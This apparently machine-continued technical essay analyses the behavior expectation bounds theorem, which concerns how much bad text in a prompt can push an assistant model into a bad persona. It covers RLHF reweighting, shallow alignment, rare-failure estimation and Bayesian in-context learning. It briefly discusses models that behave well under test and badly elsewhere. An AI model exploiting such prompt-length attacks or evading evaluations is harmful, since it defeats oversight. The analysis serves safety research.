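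Developers can change the pattern with further training. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B chat on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which raised its divergence from the pretrained model over later tokens. When an answer already contained 40 harmful tokens, the original chat model produced harmful output in 57.0 percent of cases, and the retrained model did so in 4.5 percent. On such text, the retrained model's shortfall probably keeps growing for longer, which leaves less weight for a component that continues the harmful answer.

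Later methods spread the divergence in different ways. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) adjusts responses at inference and reports divergences of about 5 at most token positions and close to 8 at later ones. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety, reports a divergence from the base model that stays high throughout its safety data but is low on general data. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before committing to an answer, and the divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions peaks near the token that marks the decision, then gradually vanishes.

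If the log-ratio on bad text followed the same patterns, they would have opposite implications for the mixture assumption. If the divergence vanished after the decision, the shortfall would level off, as in shallow alignment but later in the answer. If the divergence stayed high, the shortfall would grow with every token, shrinking the weight of any component that writes long bad answers.

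## What RLHF does to prior weight and distinguishability

Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF lowers α, the prior weight of the model's badly behaved component, but raises β, that component's distinguishability from the rest of the model. If so, an assistant model might misbehave less often on its own but still need no more bad text in its prompt than a pretrained model does before it misbehaves.

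### The comparison with a pretrained model

The evidence for the conjecture comes from repeating the convergence experiment on Llama 2 13B, the pretrained counterpart of the chat model. Wolf and colleagues used the falling divergence between the proxy and the model to estimate a β of 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's value. The ratio was similar for agreeableness and anti-immigration. The pretrained model also gave some bad responses after a single bad sentence, when the chat model's responses were still all good.

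A fivefold increase in β could offset a very large drop in α. If α is 0.1 before RLHF and ε is 0.1, the guaranteed prompt gets longer only if RLHF lowers α below about 4 × 10⁻¹².

However, the comparison is flawed because the two models were given differently formatted text. TheText for the pretrained model, for which chat markers have no special meaning, had line breaks, while the text for the chat model had turn markers. With line breaks, the chat model's divergence from its proxy had stayed near 20 nats, so the same slope method would have given a β close to zero.

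Even if the formats matched, the slope would depend on α as well as β. In the toy language, the slope over the first three sentences is about 0.27 nats per sentence with α = 0.01, but only about 0.06 with α = 0.5. Lowering α alone makes the slope about four times steeper, so the measured factor of five could come largely from a lower α.

The shape of the behavioral change is better evidence. In a mixture, α determines when the model's behavior turns bad, and β determines how abruptly. Raising the posterior weight of P− from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.4 nats, which is about three sentences at β = 1.5 but less than one at β = 7.5. Wolf and colleagues report a smoother change in the pretrained model, as the conjecture predicts. But the formats still differed, and they averaged the pretrained model's behavior over only five prompts. Averaging can itself make an abrupt change look smooth.

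They also suggest that the conjecture may explain why Perez and colleagues found that some undesired behaviors became more common with more RLHF. This is doubtful because that study asked the models questions without first supplying a long run of bad text, so a higher rate of bad answers suggests a larger α for those behaviors, not a smaller one.

### RLHF as a reweighting of texts

An idealized version of RLHF makes it possible to calculate what happens to α. RLHF usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If π₀ is the pretrained distribution, π the trained one and r(x) the reward for text x, the objective is

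average of r(x) under π − τ × (KL divergence of π from π₀),

where τ is the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible π is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/τ)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof, which is short. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x) = τ log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + τ log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

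τ log Z − τ × (KL divergence of π from π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update in which π₀ is the prior and exp(r(x)/τ) is the evidence. Suppose that π₀ is a mixture of P− and P+, that every text from P− earns the same reward, and that every text from P+ earns Δr more. Training then lowers the log-odds of P− by Δr/τ, much as an aligning prompt would. The relative probabilities of texts within each component stay the same, so β and γ do not change.

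With α = 0.1, Δr = 2 and τ = 0.1, the odds of P− fall from 1/9 to (1/9) × e⁻²⁰, or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and log 1/α rises from 2.3 to 22.2. The table also uses a pretrained β of 1.5 and a margin ε of 0.1.

| | log 1/α | β | Guaranteed prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 2.3 | 1.5 | 4.0, so 4 sentences |
| After RLHF, β unchanged | 22.2 | 1.5 | 17.3, so 18 sentences |
| After RLHF, β five times larger | 22.2 | 7.5 | 3.5, so 4 sentences |

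If the conjectured factor of five is right, RLHF could make unprompted bad behavior hundreds of millions of times rarer without lengthening the guaranteed prompt. The reweighting with constant rewards explains only the drop in α.

### Reward that varies within a component

Constant rewards for each component can only be an approximation, because reward depends only on the text. A text that both components can produce gets the same reward whichever one produced it. If the divergence of P− from P+ is finite, P+ can produce every text that P− can, so the reward gap can be exactly constant only if it is zero.

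In general, training multiplies the odds of P− by Z−/Z+, where Z− is the average of exp(r(x)/τ) over texts from P− and Z+ is the same average over texts from P+. The result is still a mixture over whole texts, but the reweighting also changes the two components, which changes β and γ.

In the toy language, suppose the reward grows with the number of courtesies, so that training multiplies a text's weight by a fixed factor for each one. Both components become politer:

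| Factor per courtesy | Chance of an insult from P− | Average score of P− | Divergence of P− from P+ | Change in the odds of P− per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 80% | −0.60 | 1.36 nats | × 1 |
| 3 | 57% | −0.14 | 1.24 nats | × 0.50 |
| 10 | 29% | +0.43 | 0.70 nats | × 0.31 |

Here β falls, contrary to the conjecture. If the factor exceeds four, P− produces more courtesies than insults, so it no longer counts as ill-behaved and the theorem doesn't apply to this split. The weight of P− also falls as the reward covers more text, because each additional sentence lowers its odds.

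A different reward produces a result closer to the conjecture. Suppose texts are ten sentences long and training divides the weight of any text by 100 if it contains at least one insult. Almost every text from P− contains one, so P− hardly changes. P+ now puts much less weight on texts with insults, and its chance of opening with an insult drops from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent. The divergence over the first sentence rises from 1.36 to 4.2 nats, while the odds of P− fall by a factor of about 36, or 3.6 nats.

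But this protection disappears after a single insult. The first insult now supplies 5.6 nats of evidence instead of 2.1, which exactly cancels the drop in the prior log-odds. The trained model then continues the text just as the pretrained one would, because the penalty applies only to the first insult. The later divergence is again 1.36 nats, so β in the theorem's sense has barely changed, although measuring only the first sentence would suggest that it had tripled. This resembles the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues describe, in which training mainly changes how an answer begins.

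Mistakes in the reward limit how far α can fall. If one in a thousand texts from P− gets as much reward as a text from P+, then Z−/Z+ is at least 0.001, so the log-odds of P− fall by at most 6.9 nats, however small τ is. In the worked example, log 1/α would reach only about 9 instead of 22. The texts that survive from P− would be mostly those the reward model wrongly scored as good, which is close to Nardo's argument that RLHF does not remove a character who hides its nature.

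### Why the weight stays above zero

If the reward is finite, exp(r(x)/τ) is positive. The ideal optimum therefore gives nonzero probability to every text that the pretrained model could produce, and α stays positive if it was positive before.

Korbak and colleagues discuss two ways to reduce a weight to exactly zero. One is to drop the KL penalty, so that the optimal policy puts all its probability on the texts with the highest reward. This removes P− if none of those texts is bad, but the model also loses the variety of its language. The other is a filter that multiplies the probability of acceptable texts by 1 and that of unacceptable ones by 0, then renormalizes. This preserves the relative probabilities of the acceptable texts. But a real filter makes mistakes, and one that misses 0.1 percent of the texts from P− lowers the log-odds of P− by no more than the faulty reward above does.

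Actual training also stops short of the ideal optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. But a limit on divergence does little to stop training from removing P−. Completely removing a component with a weight of 0.1 moves the model only log(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, from where it started.

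The objective also barely rewards reducing a weight that is already tiny. In the worked example, the ideal α is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but a model with α = 10⁻⁶ scores less than a millionth of a reward unit below the maximum. RLHF often trains on responses sampled from the model, and at α = 10⁻⁶ about one in a million would come from P−. Once bad responses stop appearing in the samples, training can reduce α further only through generalization from other examples. The real α may therefore be far larger than the formula predicts, or smaller if the model generalizes well.

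Developers can also exclude unlikely outputs when the model generates text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable ones. Such a rule can make the chance of a bad unprompted response exactly zero. But the rule doesn't apply to the user's prompt, which can contain text the model would never generate under it. Wolf and colleagues note that their prompts still work with these methods, because the whole model converges to P−.

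The toy language with α = 0.01 shows the effect. The middle column excludes sentences with a probability below 0.2, and the last column shows the result of always picking the likelier sentence.

| Insults in the prompt | Average score, full sampling | Average score, cut-off at 0.2 | Average score, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.37 | −0.37 | −1 |
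| 4 | −0.57 | −0.57 | −1 |

The cut-off keeps the bad component from affecting the output until the prompt makes it likely enough. Greedy decoding delays the change in behavior by about a sentence, but the model then behaves worse than P− does on average.

### What "unprompted" means for an assistant

Wolf and colleagues define P as the distribution of the unprompted model, whether it comes straight from pretraining or from RLHF. For a pretrained model this is clear enough, since it can write a document from the first word. An assistant model normally writes only after a user has written something, and RLHF rewards its replies, not the user's messages. If x is the message and y the reply, the ideal optimum holds separately for each message:

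π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ)/Z(x).

The RLHF objective doesn't include the probability of the prompt x. If P were the distribution over conversations in which the model writes both sides, α would partly reflect how often the model writes abusive user messages, which RLHF never penalized. Splitting these conversations by the user's tone would not give a suitable P−, because the assistant may answer an abusive message politely.

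It makes more sense to take the message as given and ask how likely a bad reply is. With a constant reward gap, the log-odds that the reply comes from P− are lower by Δr/τ than the pretrained model's log-odds after the same message. For a single exchange, this reduction is equivalent to lowering α before the conversation starts. In the worked example, the message must supply about 22 nats of evidence to make a bad reply as likely as a good one.

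In a longer conversation the two descriptions differ. Suppose that training applies the same 20-nat penalty to each reply, and that each exchange of bad text adds 5 nats to the pretrained model's log-odds. The log-odds of a bad reply are then about −22 at first, −17, −12, −7 and −2 in the next four turns, and positive after that. The log-probability that every reply is bad is roughly the sum of the negative values, about −61 nats, so α for whole conversations can be no larger than about e⁻⁶¹. Yet the replies turn bad after five exchanges, as they would with a prior of e⁻²². A tiny α calculated over whole conversations can therefore make a model look much harder to misalign than it is.

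### Fitted priors and learning rates

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to separate the prior from the rate of learning by fitting a curve to model behavior. They measured how the probability of the next example changes as a prompt supplies more examples of the same task. In the two-task form of their law, this probability after n examples is

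(ρ p^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ) q^(Kn+1))/(ρ p^(Kn) + (1 − ρ) q^(Kn)).

Here ρ is the prior probability of the task, p is the probability of one of the task's examples under that task, and q is the probability of the same example under the alternative. K is the learning efficiency, with which an example can count for more or less than one Bayesian update. Each example raises the task's log-odds by K log(p/q), so K log(p/q) corresponds to β, and ρ corresponds to α.

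Arora and colleagues first trained small models on text from five hidden Markov models in equal proportions. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been. When they fitted the curves to only the first 5 percent of the examples, their law predicted the rest with an average error of 4.9 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for the best alternative.

They then fine-tuned the models on text from only one of the five sources. Beyond a certain amount of training, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that source, and this took more training in larger models. They also tried direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. This lowered the probabilities the models gave even to typical text from the preferred source, and all the curves fitted worse as training continued. Post-training can therefore change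 the components as well as their weights.

For real models, Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They used one set of harmful requests and three sets of yes-or-no questions about personality traits. On all four, the tuned model had a lower fitted prior for unsafe behavior, which they show only in plots. Generally, they found that safety training lowers the starting point of such long-context curves but does not stop enough examples from bringing the behavior back. The other fitted values are less consistent with a change in the prior alone:

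| Data | K, base | K, tuned | p, base | p, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

*For each personality trait, the range covers answers that express the trait and answers that reject it.*

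K more than doubled on the harmful requests but fell by more than half on the personality questions, so K alone supports the conjecture only for the harmful requests. However, β corresponds to K log(p/q), and the published tables do not list q. If people with and without a trait give opposite answers, q is one minus the other group's p. Under that assumption, K log(p/q) rises at least threefold on all three traits, and on Machiavellianism it rises from about 0.07 to at least 0.32 nats per example. This rough calculation supports the conjecture, but it depends heavily on values of q close to zero, which a fitted curve cannot determine well.

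On the harmful requests, by contrast, the tuned model's p is 0.39, so according to the fitted curve, even unlimited examples would raise the probability of the measured bad response to only 39 percent, compared with 85 percent in the base model. In the theorem's terms, training would have changed P− itself and not only its weight. The values for harmful requests are the least reliable in the table, because the typical error of the tuned model's fit was about 19 percent of the average value on this set, compared with about 2 percent on the personality questions.

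In Arora and colleagues' fits, instruction tuning changed K and p on every unsafe set, so the fits do not support their conclusion that it changes the prior over tasks but not the model's knowledge of them. They also acknowledge that curves with no Bayesian interpretation fit about equally well, so ρ and K may not measure a prior and a rate of updating.

### Whether testing could show that α is zero

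The theorem would not apply if α were exactly zero for every suitable P−, but sampling many responses without finding a bad one can only put an upper limit on α. Since scores can't go below −1, P− must produce a negative-scoring sentence with probability at least |γ|, so α is at most the model's failure rate divided by |γ|. After a million independent samples without a failure, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about three in a million. With γ = −0.6, α is then at most about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

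This limit never reaches zero. Lowering it to the worked example's weight of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 22 billion clean samples. Testing with bad prompts is far more sensitive, because a prompt with 20 nats of evidence would raise that weight back to 10 percent. But a clean result on such a test rules out only components that would have been likely to generate the tested prompts, and there is no complete list of candidates for P−.

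Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, proves a more general limit on testing. If two hypotheses about a model predict identical behavior in every interaction a test covers and different behavior elsewhere, the test produces the same distribution of results under both, so no number of repetitions can tell them apart. The paper presents this as a problem with models that can detect signs of an evaluation and adapt to them. The proof doesn't assume this ability, only that two such hypotheses exist, but the ability makes such pairs more plausible.

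Santos-Grueiro's theorem does not apply directly to P− in the behavior expectation bounds theorem, because P− also misbehaves in the tested interactions and so always leaves a statistical trace, though one as small as α. It better describes a component that behaves well throughout the test and badly elsewhere, such as Nardo's waluigi. That component fails the condition on γ, so proving that no suitable P− exists would not rule it out. Santos-Grueiro still considers tests useful for finding particular failures and for putting an upper bound on how often they occur under the tested conditions.

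Researchers are developing ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares several such methods on small models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ in models with one, two or four layers. Their method divides a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, if an event consists of eight steps, and each has a one in ten chance given the previous ones, the event has a probability of 10⁻⁸.

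The smallest of these probabilities corresponds to a log 1/α of about 21, within the range that Wolf and colleagues suggest for the Llama 2 chat model. However, the methods estimate how often a particular token ranks highest for randomly drawn inputs, which is much simpler than persistent bad behavior. Parulekar and Liu found that methods that search for triggering inputs often find none for the rarest tokens and estimate exactly zero, even though the true probability is positive. A method that uses the model's internal activations avoids this but tends to overestimate rare events. The accuracy of their own method depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the real activations.

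Finding no failures in a test is therefore weak evidence that the model's failure rate is zero. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) finds that failure rates vary widely between harmful requests, and treats requests that never produced a failure as having an unknown low rate instead of a rate of zero. The same caution applies to α, which is also harder to infer because the failure rate includes occasional bad sentences from P+.

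## Whether assistant models update on context as a mixture would

Counting failures provides little information about α, but researchers can also test the mixture assumption by examining how a model responds to its context. In a mixture, each sentence adds its log-ratio to the log-odds of P−, so two sentences with the same log-ratio count equally wherever they appear in the prompt. Once P− dominates, the bad behavior persists until contrary sentences outweigh the evidence for P−.

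A prompt of three insults and two courtesies separates the toy mixture from the slow-switching model, in which the bad character leaves with probability 0.1 after each sentence:

| Order of the prompt | Mixture | Slow-switching model |
|---|---|---|
| Insults first | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Courtesies first | 0.52 | 0.27 |

*Average score of the next sentence, with α = 0.01.*

In the mixture, P− has a posterior weight of 20 percent in either order. The slow-switching model gives more weight to recent sentences, because older ones may come from a different character.

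But an effect of order doesn't rule out every mixture. In the toy language, each component generates sentences independently of earlier ones, so a sentence has the same log-ratio wherever it appears. In real components, a sentence's probability would depend on what came before it. For example, an apology may reveal more about the speaker after an insult than before one, and exact Bayesian updating would then depend on order too.

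### In-context learning as inference

Some of the best evidence for Bayesian updating comes from small networks trained on a known mixture. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) considered training documents that each have a single latent concept, such as "short biography". The concept sets the transition probabilities of the hidden Markov model that generates the document. In a biography, the hidden state might move from name to nationality to occupation while the concept stays the same.

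This is a mixture over whole texts, although the state can change within each component. The theorem's main assumption therefore allows some switching within a text. But if the good and bad characters are states within one concept, no component stays bad, and the earlier objection about switching characters applies.

A model that has learned such a distribution exactly will infer the concept from its prompt. The difficulty is that a typical prompt for in-context learning, such as a list of names and nationalities, looks unlike any training document. Each jump from one example to the next is improbable and may mislead the model about the concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's best guess still becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that

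KL divergence of the right concept from each wrong one, summed over the tokens of an example > error from the jumps.

Suppose each token supplies 0.5 nats of evidence and the jumps between examples subtract 3 nats per example. A ten-token example then yields a net 2 nats, but a five-token example supplies only 2.5 nats, so the condition fails. Distinguishability in the behavior expectation bounds doesn't include this subtraction, because the theorem's prompt is continuous text from P−. A list of unrelated bad sentences would provide less net evidence per token.

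To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, drawn equally from five concepts. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type. Both became more accurate when prompts contained more or longer examples. Extra examples did not help when the training data came from only one concept or had random transitions. Examples of concepts absent from training also failed, which fits the theorem's requirement that α be positive, since a prompt can only select a component already in the mixture.

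Even these networks updated imperfectly. With the same four examples in the prompt, a transformer's accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percent across the 24 possible orders. Networks that predicted ordinary text about equally well also differed in in-context accuracy. In one setting, a 12-layer transformer with a validation loss of 1.33 reached 81 percent, while an LSTM with a loss of 1.35 reached 96 percent. A good fit to the training distribution therefore doesn't guarantee that a network updates on unusual text as the mixture would, and a long run of bad text is unusual for an assistant model.

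### Personas and the number of examples

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested four assistant models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They filled prompts with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions in the character of one of five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They then measured the probability that the next answer would also fit the persona.

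They combined this with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state as it processes text. The vector is the difference between the model's average states on two contrasting sets of text. Their formula covers both kinds of influence:

log-odds of the persona = b + gN^(1−d) + am

Here b is the prior log-odds, N the number of examples and m the size of the steering vector, while g and a set the strength of the examples and of the steering. The exponent d determines how quickly further examples lose force. (The paper uses α and γ for d and g, which would clash with their meanings here.)

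If d were zero, evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, as it does in the toy mixture. Bigelow and colleagues instead made it grow more slowly, because earlier studies had found that predictions improve as a power law of context length. On this scale, the probability of a persona answer followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and then leveling off.

The slowdown increases the prompt length needed to bring out the persona. Without steering, the persona becomes more likely than not after (−b/g)^(1/(1−d)) examples. If b = −5 and g = 1, that is 5 examples with d = 0 and 25 with d = 0.5. Lowering b to −10 raises these numbers to 10 and 100. Wolf and colleagues allow for the same kind of fading evidence in their appendix, where η plays the role of d.

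For the smaller Llama model, the formula's predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The other models gave similar results, and the 70-billion-parameter model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. But Bigelow and colleagues held out steering strengths, not prompt lengths, so the correlation doesn't show that the formula can predict the effect of longer prompts from shorter ones. They also fitted averages over 100 prompts, which the formula fits better than it fits individual prompts.

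The level at which the curves flatten is evidence against frequent switching. If the model had a one in ten chance of leaving the persona after each exchange, and the alternative character gave opposite answers, the curve would flatten near 90 percent. The measured curves approached 100 percent, but Bigelow and colleagues had chosen datasets on which they expected this to happen within 128 examples. The result may differ for harmful requests, where the tuned model's curve leveled off at 39 percent in Arora and colleagues' fit.

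All the examples in a prompt supported the persona, so the experiment couldn't show how contrary evidence affects the models. It also didn't show whether a persona persists once the examples stop, since a model could match every curve and still return to its usual character after a few replies.

### Components or a continuous range

The steering results are relevant to whether a persona is a separate component or a point on a continuous scale. For small steering vectors, the log-odds of a persona answer changed roughly in proportion to the vector's size. Steering towards the persona reduced the number of examples needed, and steering away from it increased that number. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior, which corresponds to changing α but not β.

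This interpretation holds only within a limited range. Very large steering vectors pushed the answers towards an equal split between yes and no, even after many examples. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such models may represent the relevant belief differently, or that their own method of finding the vector failed.

A gradual response is consistent with a mixture of two separate components, because their posterior weights change gradually, but a model with a single adjustable level of rudeness would respond gradually too. Longer outputs could distinguish the two. If P− and P+ in the toy language have equal posterior weights, the next sentence is an insult with probability 0.45. A single character could also insult the reader with probability 0.45 at every step. Over ten sentences, however, the mixture produces between three and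 six insults in only about 10 percent of texts, because its texts are usually either mostly rude or mostly polite. The single character produces that many in about 80 percent of texts.

Bigelow and colleagues found results that support the idea that examples and steering combine by adding log-odds. Intermediate log-odds could represent uncertainty between two characters or one character of intermediate strength, and only the first provides the mixture components that the theorem requires. The results don't determine which is correct, because they measured only the probability of the next yes or no, which is the same in both cases.

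### The martingale property

A different test concerns what happens when a model continues a text on its own. Suppose the prompt in the toy language is two insults. The chance of an insult in the next sentence is then 37.5 percent. If the next sentence is an insult, the chance for the sentence after it rises to 68.7 percent, and if it is a courtesy, the chance falls to 18.8 percent. Averaged over the two outcomes, the chance is

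0.375 × 0.687 + 0.625 × 0.188 = 0.375,

exactly what it was before. The mixture can't expect its own text to change its prediction in a particular direction, since an expected change would already be part of the prediction. This is the martingale property.

The property distinguishes a fixed character from one that switches. After four insults, the toy mixture gives a 78 percent chance of an insult in the next sentence and the same chance in the tenth if nobody intervenes. The slow-switching model gives 70 percent for the next sentence but 33 percent for the tenth.

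*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the property with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the order of the patients carries no information, the average prediction for patient 51 must equal that for patient 100. Otherwise the model's average prediction about the drug would be changing because of results the model itself had generated.

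They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although not every model in every experiment. Each prompt contained a series of independent observations, and the model continued the series. Falck and colleagues compared the continuations with those of a standard Bayesian model:

| Data | Observations in the prompt | Observations generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly consistent with the property; GPT-4 was the main exception |
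| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Normally distributed numbers | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by all models except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

GPT-3.5 also deviated from the Bayesian model in other settings with normally distributed numbers. In a further test on coin flips, Falck and colleagues measured how quickly a model's uncertainty fell as the prompt grew. The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly than Bayesian updating predicts, which agrees with the slow accumulation of evidence in Bigelow and colleagues' fits.

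On the coin flips, the larger GPT-3 model followed the property more closely than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 more closely than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain the difference. If so, studies of pretrained models would overstate how closely assistant models follow Bayes' rule. The three models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning.

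Violations in long continuations are less surprising. Falck and colleagues point out that even a model with only a small chance of departing from the task at each step will probably do so eventually. If that chance is 1 percent, the probability of at least one departure is 22 percent over 25 steps and 63 percent over 100. They therefore limited most of their tests to short continuations. These departures still matter for the theorem because they shrink a component's weight in the same way as changes of character do.

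### Why the test does not refute the theorem

The property applies to predictions about data whose order carries no information, and the theorem does not assume such data. The components of its mixture may depend on earlier text. If P− produces more insults as a text goes on, the chance of an insult will drift upwards even if the model follows Bayes' rule exactly. In any true mixture, the posterior weight of P− must stay the same on average, but Falck and colleagues did not measure that weight. Their results count against a mixture of simple, unchanging sources for these particular data, but they don't exclude a mixture whose components change their behavior over the course of a text.

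Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) give another reply in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors, since the order of examples affects their answers, but argue that the size of the error matters more. They measure this error by the extra log-loss a model incurs when predicting each item in turn. For data from a Bayesian source, the extra loss equals the sum of the KL divergences between the Bayesian predictions and the model's.

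They also show how order affects this sum. The expected loss for a single order equals the loss of a predictor that averages over all orders, plus a non-negative term for the extra loss from relying on one arbitrary order.

Chlon and colleagues tested the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, mixing 1 percent of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions to avoid probabilities near zero. After 256 examples, the extra loss per prediction was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger on sequences of two symbols, and 0.039 and 0.022 bits on sequences of four. The models were closer to the Bayesian predictor than to one that simply uses the frequencies seen so far. The difference was clearest after few examples, and with many examples the two predictors become nearly the same.

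Order can still affect predictions substantially when the average error is small. Under one of Chlon and colleagues' inequalities, an error of 0.020 bits allows the predictions for two orders to differ by about 17 percentage points in a typical case.

A more serious limitation for the theorem is that the error is averaged over typical text, and text from P− is rare by assumption. Suppose α is 10⁻⁸ and the components differ by 20 nats per sentence. A model without P− would be identical to P+, and its average divergence from the mixture would be at most 10⁻⁸ × 20 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats per sentence. The smallest error that Chlon and colleagues report for these sequences, 0.011 bits or 0.0076 nats per symbol, is about 38,000 times larger. So even if measurements on ordinary prediction tasks show that a model is almost Bayesian, only measurements on long bad texts can show whether it contains a rare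 bad component.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current assistant models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Martingale Score* (2025) introduces a measure that compares the belief a model states at the start with the one it states after reasoning or seeing further evidence. The score is the slope of a straight line that predicts the change in belief from the initial belief. For a Bayesian reasoner, the initial belief would not predict the direction of the change, so the slope would be zero.

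A positive slope indicates entrenchment. Suppose the predicted change is 0.2 times the initial belief, minus 0.1. A belief held with probability 0.9 then rises to 0.98 on average, and one held with probability 0.1 falls to 0.02. If a model treated its own character this way, a slight tendency towards bad behavior could grow during reasoning without any new evidence from the user. But the measure concerns stated beliefs about a question, so applying it to character is speculative.

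The conversation theorem counts the model's replies as evidence for P+, so reasoning seems to protect a model. With the agreeableness values and δ = 0.1, counting 40 sentences of reasoning as one reply adds 60 + 7 + 1 = 68 sentences to the guaranteed prompt. This is an inference from the theorem, not a result of Wolf and colleagues. It also assumes that the reasoning stays in the context and that the user can write more text after it. If the developer removes the reasoning before the next turn, its evidence is lost.

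In an exact mixture, text that the model generates within a single turn leaves the posterior weight of P− unchanged on average (the martingale property). After two insults in the toy language, for example, that weight is 39.3 percent. If the model then writes a long passage before its answer, the passage comes from P− in 39.3 percent of cases and raises the weight almost to 1. In the other cases, the weight falls almost to 0. The passage commits the model to one character or the other, but it doesn't make a bad answer less likely overall.

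The conversation theorem avoids this conclusion only by assuming that the replies favor P+. If reasoning does make a model more resistant to bad prompts, it is probably because training has changed what the model writes in response to them. For instance, a model that had learned to assess each request afresh would give less weight to earlier bad text than a mixture does. This is also an inference, which an experiment could test by varying the length of the bad text with and without reasoning.

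Bigelow, Falck, Chlon and their colleagues studied models that answer directly, almost all from 2024 or earlier, and did not run this experiment. It is still an open question whether the S-shaped curve also describes reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, and whether reasoning shifts the curve or changes its shape.

### The claim that mistakes are unpredictable

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that nobody can efficiently predict how many mistakes an aligned model will make on a harmful request. The number of mistakes is a different quantity from the length of a misaligning prompt, so their argument does not conflict with a formula that gives that length.

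Spelda and Stritecky treat the model as a learner that predicts whether each token belongs to the safest possible response. In learning theory, the best guarantee on the number of mistakes is the Littlestone dimension of the class of possible targets. This is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force even the best learner to make by choosing yes-or-no questions. For example, if four possible targets cover every combination of answers to two questions, the opponent can force two mistakes, so the dimension is 2.

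Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved in 2017 that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor for every class, assuming a standard but unproven conjecture about computational difficulty. Spelda and Stritecky apply the result to the class of safe responses and conclude that developers can't predict a model's mistakes efficiently, and that attackers can't either unless they know the safe responses.

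The step from the general result to a particular model is weak, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in most cases that arise in practice. Spelda and Stritecky also use a safe sentence of 13 tokens as an example with a mistake bound of 13, but that number is just the length of the sentence. An opponent needs at least 2¹³, or 8,192, different possible targets to force 13 mistakes, and if the learner knows that a particular sentence is the only target, the dimension is zero.

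Their empirical evidence consists of a few requests about the 2017 proof. When the prompt included the proof's text, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash began their answers with the expected sentence. The same technique worked on two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. A misleading hint produced a wrong answer. These tests show that context can steer current models, but they don't involve harmful behavior or measure how the effect depends on prompt length.

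Even if the unpredictability result holds for a real model, it is compatible with the theorem. Wolf and colleagues' formula takes α, β and ε as given and gives a length at which some prompt is guaranteed to work. It doesn't predict the model's next reply or how many tokens of that reply will differ from a safe reply. In the toy language, one can calculate the guaranteed length of seven sentences without knowing the Littlestone dimension. The formula would remain valid, though unusable, if α and β were impossible to measure.

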